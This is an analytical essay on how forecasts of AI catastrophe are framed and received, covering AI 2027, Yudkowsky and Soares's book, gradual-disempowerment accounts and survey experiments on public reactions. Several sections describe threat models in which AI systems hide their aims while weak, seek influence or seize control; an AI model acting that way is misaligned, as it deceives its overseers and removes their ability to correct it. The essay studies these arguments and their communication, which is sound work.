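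Lifland knows that the exact story is improbable. He described a trade-off in which vague statements are more often true but detailed ones are more useful. He also pointed out that a cautious author can err by leaving out unlikely events. Suppose there is a 3% chance of some wild event each month, and the author always writes the most likely outcome for that month, which is that nothing wild happens. The chance of three years passing without such an event is only about 33%, so the story is wrong about two times in three. Lifland thought his team had, if anything, included too few strange events, but each additional one would have given critics something easy to mock.

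Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, added that any actual future will also be full of unlikely particulars. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a scenario because its details probably won't come true, but it doesn't tell readers how much to believe. They would also need to know which parts the authors meant as predictions and which they made up to fill out the story. Lifland says the team meant the broad points about timing, the AI's disloyalty and the government's involvement seriously, but had to fill in much of the rest.

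### The rising curve

Many forecasts of rupture rest on a chart that bends upwards. In *AI 2027*, the chart shows the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research group METR reported in March 2025 that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months after that.

If the length is one hour today and doubles every four months, it will be 8 hours after one year, 64 after two, and 512, or about thirteen working weeks, after three. A reader who saw the 7-hour gain in the first year and expects the same gain in each of the next two would predict 22 hours after three years, but the actual gains in the second and third years are 56 and 448 hours.

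Her mistake is an example of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it multiplies by a constant factor, because people project it by adding a constant amount. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, cite a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria and later work that found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it. They think it weakens *AI 2027* in particular, because readers have no feel for the growth in the story and so find it unrealistic and easy to dismiss. In the example above, a reader who expects 22 hours and sees a forecast of 512 will think it more than twenty times too high. Their explanation is a plausible inference from the earlier experiments, but a reader may also doubt the story for better reasons, such as not believing that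 the doubling will continue.

The chart's scale also affects how readers see the forecast. On an ordinary scale that reaches 512 hours, the first year takes up less than 2% of the height, and the line looks almost flat before it rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced, the same numbers form a straight line. Readers can extend that line with a ruler, which protects them from exponential growth bias, but the chart looks far less dramatic.

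A curve also makes one future look like the natural continuation of the past. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the one-hour task would grow to only about 35 hours in three years, roughly a fourteenth of the length projected at the faster rate. METR's data supported both rates, depending on the years included.

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project wrote that if the trend "continues to speed up", AIs could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person years. Lifland and Jurkovic put the starting point in 2025 at 15 minutes. Six doublings at a steady four months each would raise that to 16 hours, or two working days. Reaching even one working year of 2,000 hours would take about thirteen doublings, averaging less than two months each. Nearly all of the difference between two days and several years therefore comes from the assumption that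 the trend speeds up.

Lifland gave a 45% chance that, even before AI started helping with the research, each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, a 45% chance that the pace would hold steady, and a 10% chance that it would slow. A single line on a chart can show only one of these possibilities. In the accelerating case, if the first doubling takes four months, the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) add up to 40 months, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

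### The flat conditional

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) states its forecast in the six words of its title. The pairing of "anyone" and "everyone" makes the sentence easy to repeat and rules out a better result for a careful company or a friendly country. The "if" matters most, because it lets the forecast be true even if nobody ever builds the machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that nobody will. It also makes the remedy clear, which is not to build it. Because the title gives no date, it can't become outdated as *AI 2027*'s can.

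The sentence inside the book is longer and more careful than the title. It applies to an artificial superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and on something like the present understanding of AI. A person could accept it and still hope that researchers will find a much better method in thirty years, a hope the title rules out. The authors add that they are not exaggerating for effect, but that the situation is not hopeless because no such machine exists yet.

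*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no probability in its title and sounds certain. Alexander, reviewing the book for Astral Codex Ten, found Yudkowsky and Soares "kind of cagey" about their own probability of human extinction and guessed that it was around 95 to 99%. He puts his own below 25%. Others who fear the same machines also consider outcomes that the title leaves out. Lifland, whose own story ends in extinction, told AXRP that he thinks it less than 50% likely that an AI with hostile goals would kill everyone. He argued that it would need very few resources to keep people alive and might care about them slightly.

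Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for bluntness in the institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He wrote that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by an idea and treat it as embarrassing. He described a dinner at which his colleagues cautiously told an elected official that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also thought that understatement looks suspicious. He asked why anyone who expected everybody to die would settle for SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file what amounted to annual safety reports. He thought politicians had taken the bill for an attempt by established companies to regulate their rivals.

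His best evidence was the praise the book collected before publication. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He admitted that the sample was filtered. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and few of the celebrities who got unsolicited emails replied. The endorsements show that a blunt message can win over some respectable people, but people who agreed to read a book and lend their names to it are a poor guide to how the general public would respond.

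### The sentence with famous names

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre presented the short text as a way for experts to voice a worry many found hard to raise, and to see how many others shared it.

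The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI risk names an event, extinction, but gives no date, probability, mechanism or condition, so people with very different views could sign it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think AI companies should stop, signed it, and so did the heads of those companies. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 99% can both call it a priority. The statement also doesn't call for any specific action. The word "alongside" is effective because it groups AI extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, which are widely taken seriously and which governments already spend money on and negotiate about.

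Readers of the one-sentence statement learn who is worried but not why, so they have to judge the claim by the people making it. The list of names also doesn't show how strongly each signatory believes the claim. A longer text would have shown those differences but lost signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to get public and media attention for AI risk. They found little sign that the attention led to interest in regulation, and internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low.

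### The analogy

Readers who accept that the signatories are worried may still wonder how a computer program could defeat eight billion people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a parable, which Alexander quotes at length. In it, gods compete over the Earth, each sponsoring a kind of creature. The ape-god announces that he has nearly won, which baffles the others. The scorpion-god objects that hominids have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god says that no creature can think its way into orbit, and doesn't see how an animal's metabolism could produce rocket fuel.

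Readers know that people reached the Moon, so they get the joke from the start, but the redwood-god's question has the same form as their own. The parable likens asking exactly how an AI would kill everyone to looking for rocket fuel inside an ape. It presents the missing mechanism as something to expect rather than a weakness in the case, on the grounds that a less intelligent player cannot foresee the winning move. A comic scene about talking trees is also much easier to remember than an argument about the limits of prediction.

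The parable relies on a single contest whose result was already known. The hominids won it over two million years, which supports the claim that intelligence is powerful but not the claim that an AI would win quickly. The bacteria-god remarks that brains have not been much of an advantage so far. Smallpox did lose, as the ape-god foretells, but most bacteria still thrive alongside humans. The same game could illustrate a future in which the less intelligent players survive.

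A second analogy is meant to explain why an AI might want something harmful. Evolution in effect trained human beings to spread their genes, but they ended up wanting status, enlightenment and fentanyl, and invented contraception. By the same logic, training an AI to please its users could produce something that wants neither users nor their pleasure. The example is Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to maximise engagement. In the simplest version, Mink cages people and forces them to chat happily all day. In a more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. In another, it spends eternity receiving strings of nonsense that trigger its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does.

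Alexander thought this part of the book remarkably good. The analogy makes vivid one kind of failure, in which the resulting desire differs from the training target. But it leaves out that engineers can test a model, examine parts of its internal workings and train it again, whereas evolution involved no such inspection and correction. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Bostrom had argued, that a clever enough system would behave well until it no longer needed to. That is a claim about AI that has to be settled by evidence about AI. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a company that aims to automate work, object to the book on these grounds in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They complain that the book's title leads a reader to expect evidence, but the book offers parables and an invented scenario.

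### The retelling on video

Far more people have probably encountered *AI 2027* on YouTube than would have read it. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, made a film of the scenario called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. Messinger (2025) reported in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the film had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time by December. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The average was a little over nine minutes per view, counting both people who clicked away at once and people who stayed to the end.

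The film's narrator first establishes Kokotajlo's record, calling him "very early and very right" about AI. He then tells viewers that the scenario "predicts the extinction of the human race", and adds after a pause, "Unless we make different choices". The scenario has two endings, written partly to show uncertainty, but the film presents them as a single prediction that people can still avert. This is an effective way to hold an audience because it tells viewers at once what is at stake and that they have some part in it, but it moves further from the authors' numbers. Critics complained that the film played down how much the dates depend on personal judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge this dependence in a note on their own forecast.

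A retelling can also add what the original left out. The same team's third film adapts the fictional scenario in the middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI company makes one fateful decision. According to 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, the presenter, Aric Floyd, interviewed Soares for five hours. He also spoke to a serving congressman, a former senior AI adviser to Donald Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who reacted to the book's claims very differently. The team included what it saw as the most important criticisms. Floyd ended up more worried than when he started, but the film closes with the argument that people can manage the danger, as they have so far managed nuclear weapons kept on high alert for decades.

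## How do sudden and gradual accounts differ, and do audiences react differently?

When Bill Joy raised his fears about self-copying machines, his friend Danny Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis treated the slow pace as a reason to expect a good outcome. People who write about AI often make the same link, equating fast change with disaster and slow change with adjustment. But a society can also be ruined slowly, and the better of Vinge's two futures would arrive suddenly.

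The pace of a change is how long it takes once it has started, which is separate from when it starts. For example, a week-long takeover could come in 2090, and a fifty-year loss of influence may already have begun.

### Where the main accounts stand

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI might destroy civilisation. In the decisive hypothesis, AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, as in the takeovers that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. In the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, such as fraud, mass surveillance, job losses and distrust of institutions, which weaken society until a further shock brings it down.

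An accumulative catastrophe can look sudden to anyone who starts watching late. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and each year's harms reduce that capacity by 5. A shock of size 30 would do no lasting damage in the first fourteen years. After fifteen years the same shock would be fatal, and the survivors would probably blame the shock rather than the earlier harms.

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Anyone who adopts that definition rules out gradual catastrophes before looking at any evidence.

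Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, combined gradual and sudden change in *What failure looks like* (2019), which rejects the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In his scenario, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure. A police system, for example, lowers the number of complaints by suppressing them. People get richer but lose the ability to steer society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper". Some systems may also have learned to seek influence, and may behave well only while it serves that aim. In the ending he calls a "bang", a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few of these systems fail, the failures spread to others, and people cannot regain control.

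Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any jump in AI's abilities or any AI plotting to take power.

Two well-known essays from 2025 describe gradual change without catastrophe. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the takeoff had already started but that people would experience it bit by bit, as each new wonder became routine. He expected very fast technical progress and great abundance, but thought that living through it would feel gentle. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of extinction probabilities, compared AI to electricity and the internet. They expected its effects to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when inventions come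 quickly. AI models have improved enormously since then, which makes their argument harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because it is about how fast people adopt technology.

| Account | How fast change comes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, Bostrom | AI gains decisive power in a short time | Extinction, unless people refuse to build the machine (Yudkowsky) or learn to control it first (Bostrom) |
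| Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis | One abrupt event | Extinction or permanent ruin |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | Years of smaller harms, then a shock | Collapse without recovery |
| Christiano | Years of handing over decisions, with or without a fast collapse | Permanent loss of control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Step by step, with no jump | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |
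| Altman | Fast progress that feels gradual | Abundance |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | Adaptation, with ordinary harms along the way |

None of these accounts describes a sudden change that turns out well. Such accounts were more common in the 1990s, and without them readers can more easily take "sudden" to mean "bad". Gradual accounts end in anything from abundance to extinction, so readers can infer almost nothing about the outcome from the word "gradual".

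### How a takeover could happen quickly

The sudden account starts from Bostrom's paperclip machine, which would try to keep itself running and gather resources even though nobody told it to. Kasirzadeh traces this behavior to Bostrom's ideas that an intelligent system can have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) and that systems with very different goals would use the same means (instrumental convergence).

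People are an obstacle to both aims because they might switch the machine off and their bodies contain useful atoms. Kasirzadeh adds an example that a leading AI textbook credits to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. In it, a machine asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job.

The argument so far doesn't require anything to happen fast. The speed comes from two more assumptions, that the machine hides its aims while it is weak and that recursive self-improvement makes it strong before anyone can respond. Suppose a system that is easy to switch off becomes impossible to stop once it is sixteen times as capable, which takes four doublings. If its abilities double every week, the change takes about a month, and a government that needs a year to pass a law will be too late. If they double every year,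 the change takes four years, and the same government has three years to spare.

Much of the disagreement between Christiano and the sudden accounts is about takeoff speed. He wrote that if takeoff is fast enough, his expectations start to resemble the stereotype he had rejected. His slow version depends on AI having time to spread through the economy. If one laboratory's system pulls far ahead, the main events happen inside that laboratory instead.

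### How people could lose control slowly

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain their mechanism. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work to earn money, and she can pay for it because she works too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Pay for work accounts for about 60%, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Companies therefore need people both as customers and as workers. On this view, the economy serves people fairly well because it cannot run without them.

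Now a company finds that AI does some of its work better and for less. It can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and AI has few equivalent costs. Rivals that require human approval for each decision become slower and lose business. Students and employers expect this to continue, so they spend less on learning the threatened skills, which makes people even less competitive.

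As wages shrink as a share of the economy, so does household spending, which used to guide what companies make. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the friendlier rules that result increase their profits. Kulveit and colleagues think people might therefore see the problem and still fail to stop it, because every institution that could help another would be under the same pressure.

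Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people decide how to spend 70 of an economy's 100 units. A generation later the economy is ten times larger, and people control a tenth of it, or 100 units. They are over 40% richer but have lost most of their say over the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that fast growth could hide it. If AI companies' demand for land and energy then triples the prices people pay, the 100 units buy what 33 used to, less than half of what people began with. This is absolute disempowerment, in which people may be unable to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

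The argument depends on AI replacing people at nearly every kind of mental work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks or made workers more productive, and people moved into other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history but argue that people will have no other jobs to move into if AI is better at those too. Critics can also point out that modern societies mostly look after children and pensioners, who produce little. But working people love them and share governments with them, and it is hard to know whether that protection would survive if hardly anyone worked.

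### Culprits, warning signs and remedies

Sudden accounts have an advantage as stories because they have a culprit. One machine has a plan, one company was reckless enough to build it, and in AI 2027 the machine even has a name. In a gradual account, the manager who replaces a department with AI, the customer who chooses the cheaper service and the minister who wants growth all behave normally. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. A reporter covering it would have no obvious person to interview.

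Gradual accounts have the advantage of connecting to news that readers already follow. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his fears about extinction differed from the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, that contrast mostly disappears, because biased systems, surveillance and AI-written propaganda would be early stages of the catastrophe as well as harms in themselves. She argues that the hypothesis could reconcile two groups that have complained for years that the other distracts the public. It could also annoy both, because those who fear extinction would have to give up the idea of a single decisive event, and those focused on present harms would have to talk about the end of civilisation.

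Warning signs are a problem for both sudden and gradual accounts. A machine that hides its aims while it is weak would pass the same tests as a harmless one, so good behaviour is poor evidence of which kind it is. Catching a system in deliberate deception would be much better evidence, which is why such discoveries matter so much in sudden accounts. In gradual accounts the signs are plentiful but ambiguous. Christiano wrote that there might be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". He expected educated people to disagree in good faith about whether life was getting better, since many of them would be getting richer.

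Christiano also pointed out that if engineers fix every small AI failure promptly, the public may never see a medium-sized one, and without one governments may not pay for expensive precautions. Kulveit and colleagues' account can at least be checked against a public statistic. If their mechanism is at work, the share of American income that goes to workers, which has long been about 60%, should fall and keep falling. A fall could have other causes, but if the share held steady for decades while AI spread everywhere, that would be strong evidence against their account.

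The two accounts also suggest different responses to readers. Someone who fears a sudden takeover can demand that a handful of companies stop, and can picture success as a treaty or a law. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment contributes to it each time she uses AI because it is cheaper. She could refuse to use AI at work, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist to be replaced by people who don't. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar difficulty, in which people want the capable AI that creates the hazard, so most of the protection has to come later, through control over how society uses it and support for those who lose their income.

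Waiting also carries a risk. Christiano told AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they will not be able to reverse the change. By then, he argued, most of those doing anything in the world would be AIs, and they would not want to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process but write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, which would be a hard message to campaign on.

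### What if the public fights back?

Jedlička, a Czech scholar, thinks Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's accounts both overlook the public. In a 2026 paper, he argues that they include only feedback that makes matters worse, as when layoffs weaken workers and so make them easier to lay off. He also expects feedback in the other direction, because layoffs make people angry and lead them to organise.

Jedlička's precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines during the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in recent hunger strikes against AI, attempts to sabotage models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' demands for rules on AI in 2023. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than mill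 hands were. Jedlička imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and welfare systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe global disempowerment.

There is better historical support for Jedlička's claim that people will resist than for the hope that resistance works. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues, whom he criticises, do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, though, as he says, they give little space to open conflict. Christiano, whose essay he does not analyse, expected popular movements for reform but thought they would mostly aim at the wrong things. He also expected some countries to slow down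 and thought they would fall behind. Jedlička and these writers therefore disagree mainly about whether resistance could succeed, and neither side has much evidence about a world in which machines can do most of the work.

Jedlička's own proposal is the "social singularity", a rupture in society caused by people expecting the technology. Jedlička models it on a bank run, in which depositors who believe that a sound bank will fail withdraw their money, which causes it to fail. Governments that expect a singularity may rush to reach it first, or they may stop the research and so prevent the event they feared.

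Jedlička uses the term only when the response is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest and slow regulation do not qualify. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill to ban superintelligence doesn't qualify either, since it hasn't become law. A ban that closed laboratories would, even if no machine had yet surpassed humans. On this view, society could change abruptly while the machines improved at a steady pace, so the speed of the technology and the speed of the upheaval would need separate forecasts. But Jedlička doesn't say when such a rupture might come or which way it would go, and he admits that upheavals are hard to foresee. He also allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out.

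### Swapping the argument for a familiar one

After a year and a half of conversations about gradual disempowerment, many of them with people who work on AI risk, Jan Kulveit found that intelligent listeners repeatedly avoided the argument without refuting it. Some replaced it with a story they already knew, such as Christiano's influence-seeking machines or a world of many competing AIs. Others answered that a different institution would solve the problem. If he explained how people might lose their economic power, they said the state would redistribute money. If he explained how the state might stop needing its citizens, they said democratic culture would prevent it. If he turned to culture, they went back to the economy or the government.

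Each answer is sensible by itself, but Kulveit objects that the same loss of dependence on people weakens all three institutions at once, so none can be counted on to save the others. This is a fair point, and it explains why a listener might think she had answered the argument when she had only moved the problem from one institution to another.

Some readers told Kulveit that he was overcomplicating things, and that people had simply read a summary, found the scenario unlikely and stopped, as they do with most arguments. Even a short academic paper takes more time than most people will give it if it has its own vocabulary. One reader noted that warnings about machines making workers redundant have repeatedly been wrong, so anyone who repeats them must explain why this time is different. Another thought that the word "gradual" suggests many decades, although AI is improving so quickly that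 the whole process might take a few years or even months. Kulveit wrote that he did not really know what was going on. His evidence comes from his own conversations with specialists, and the same kind of substitution may happen with sudden accounts. The experiments that might settle these questions have mostly tested something else.

### Do nearer dates worry people more?

Anil Menon, a political scientist at the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested how people respond to different predicted arrival dates for "transformative AI". In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in AI and robotics to replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One group was told this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and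 another in 2060. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, reported how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation.

Menon and Zhang had reason to expect that the early dates would alarm people most. Construal level theory, from psychology, holds that people think about faraway events in abstract terms and about nearby ones in concrete detail. On this view, a forecast of job losses in 2026 would make people think about next year's rent, while the same forecast for 2060 would make them think about the economy in general.

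According to the abstract reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but the same policy views.

Summaries of the study disagree about which date worried people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first reported that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" and later that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The study's abstract contradicts the claim about shorter timelines. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reported that the 2060 forecast produced more worry than the 2026 one. That claim compares the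 2060 group with people who read the 2026 forecast, while UC Merced's compares it with the control group.

Invented figures show why this matters. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a gap between two of them would need to be about 5.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. Suppose 40% of the control group were worried, against 44% of those who read 2026, 44% of those who read 2030 and 46% of those who read 2060. Only the 2060 group differs significantly from the control group, but it is two points above the 2026 group, a gap that chance could easily produce. The three groups together average 44.7%, which is 4.7 points above the control group. That difference is significant because, with 1,830 people in the combined group, a gap of about 4.5 points is enough.

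These figures would reproduce the main pattern Menon and Zhang reported, even though the date had no detectable effect. The safest reading is that a forecast about AI and jobs made people a little more worried, and that the year it named made little difference. The evidence does not show that a forecast for 2060 frightens people more than one for 2026.

ScienceBlog adds that the question about worry concerned the next decade. Someone who took the 2060 forecast literally had no reason to become more worried about the years up to 2034. Participants who did become more worried may have reacted to the thought of AI taking jobs and ignored the date, or they may have found a distant forecast more believable and become more worried in general. UC Merced suggests that credibility explains the result, but the experiment did not test how much people trusted the experts, so this is a guess.

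The public expects AI to advance more slowly than specialists do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked three groups in the spring of 2026 when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

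For the end of 2026, however, the public's median was three hours, close to the others' 3.4 and 3.5. Together, the public's two answers imply that progress nearly stops, because going from three hours to eight takes about one and a half doublings, which the public spread over a decade. These are medians from separate questions, so perhaps no single respondent believed both. Still, they look like the result of a habit of projecting growth in a straight line, and someone with that habit would find any nearby date hard to believe.

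People can also expect AI to advance quickly without expecting to lose their jobs soon or see much change in ordinary life. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares the forecasts of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but also annual economic growth of 2.5% and only small declines in the share of people working or looking for work.

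Zhang had found something similar before the current generation of chatbots. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) reports on three of her experiments, in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Scepticism about ChatGPT therefore does not fully explain the 2024 result on policy. That result also fits research Menon and Zhang cite, which found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for measures against it.

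But readers of the vignettes were worrying about work, and people who lose a job can find another, so a forecast that everyone will die may provoke quite different reactions. The vignettes also varied the year AI would arrive, not how long the change would take, so the results don't show whether a sudden catastrophe would alarm people more or less than a slow one that started on the same day.

### An experiment on pace

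No published experiment appears to have directly compared how audiences react to accounts of sudden and gradual AI catastrophe. Some surveys ask about both kinds. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 Swedes about the likelihood and timing of six developments, including mass unemployment, the deterioration of democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. Such a survey can show which futures people think are more likely, but the developments differ in many ways besides pace, and respondents don't read and react to accounts of them.

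A proper test would need at least four stories. In two of them, AI transforms society within a month, and in the other two it takes twenty years. In each pair, one story ends with people permanently losing control and the other with people adapting and living well. All four should start in the same year, be the same length, come from the same fictional expert and include the same stated probability. Four groups would each read one story, and a fifth would read about something unrelated. Researchers could then estimate the effect of pace separately from the effect of the ending, which they can't do by giving one group a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares and another a chapter of Kulveit.

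Blame is harder to hold constant, because sudden stories tend to have a culprit. Researchers could write two versions of each story, one in which a single company's AI drives the events and one in which many companies' systems do. They would also have to decide how human to make the machines sound. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment on human-sounding descriptions of AI, in which participants rate their agreement with statements about people losing control to AI before and after the treatment. The questions are different but comparable each time, so participants can't simply repeat their earlier answers. A pace experiment could use the same method.

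Such a study would need about 3,100 readers across its four main stories to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect of pace on the share of people who are concerned. Detecting whether the effect of pace is five points larger when the ending is catastrophic would take about 12,500 readers, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own sampling error. Menon and Zhang's sample would have been too small for either.

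The questions should cover worry, how believable the story seemed, and what people would support or pay for, since a sudden catastrophe might score higher on worry and lower on belief. As a check, readers should then say how long the events in their story took and how it ended. If many readers of the slow catastrophe remember twenty years of change but report that people adapted, they will have made Hillis's inference themselves.

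## Does a warning change what people believe?

Nobody has run the experiment on pace yet, but researchers have tested the simpler question of whether warnings about AI change what people believe. They usually do, but the change tends to be small, and nearly every study measured it within minutes of the warning. The most striking figures come from the weakest designs, which had no comparison group.

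### Do catastrophe headlines distract from present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, notes that The Washington Post published a similarly dismissive piece a week later. The complaint assumes that worry is limited, so people who come to fear a machine takeover will worry less about biased software or lost jobs. If so, a catastrophe forecast could do harm even if nobody acted on it.

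In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) called this the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, publishing their predictions before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with the opening lines of the stories, and the fourth read nothing. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to human survival, another's about the harm AI already does, and the third's about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone or politics. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February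 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the average answer compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

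| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not changing. When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question on a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31, which is smaller relative to the scale and was not statistically significant after correction.

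Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. In February, the headlines instead made people think AI more capable of present harms as well. Perhaps alarming news about AI makes people warier of it in general.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because a catastrophe could cause human extinction. Some people may have given a lower impact rating to an event they didn't expect to happen. The ratings date from 2024, when AI was far less capable, so concern may differ today.

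The distraction hypothesis could still hold for front pages, research grants and ministers' time. These are limited, whereas a participant in an experiment can give both dangers a ten. An experiment on individual readers therefore can't show whether talk of extinction uses up these resources. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

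### Longer warnings

In May 2024, researchers in the United States tested whole articles rather than headlines, in an experiment published the following year in *Science Communication*. The final sample included 877 people who read a 405-word mock news story about the risks of AI, 829 who read one of similar length titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and 1,330 who read only a one-sentence definition of AI. The two stories covered the same topics, including education, where the hopeful story had AI giving every pupil tailored teaching and the gloomy one warned that pupils might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

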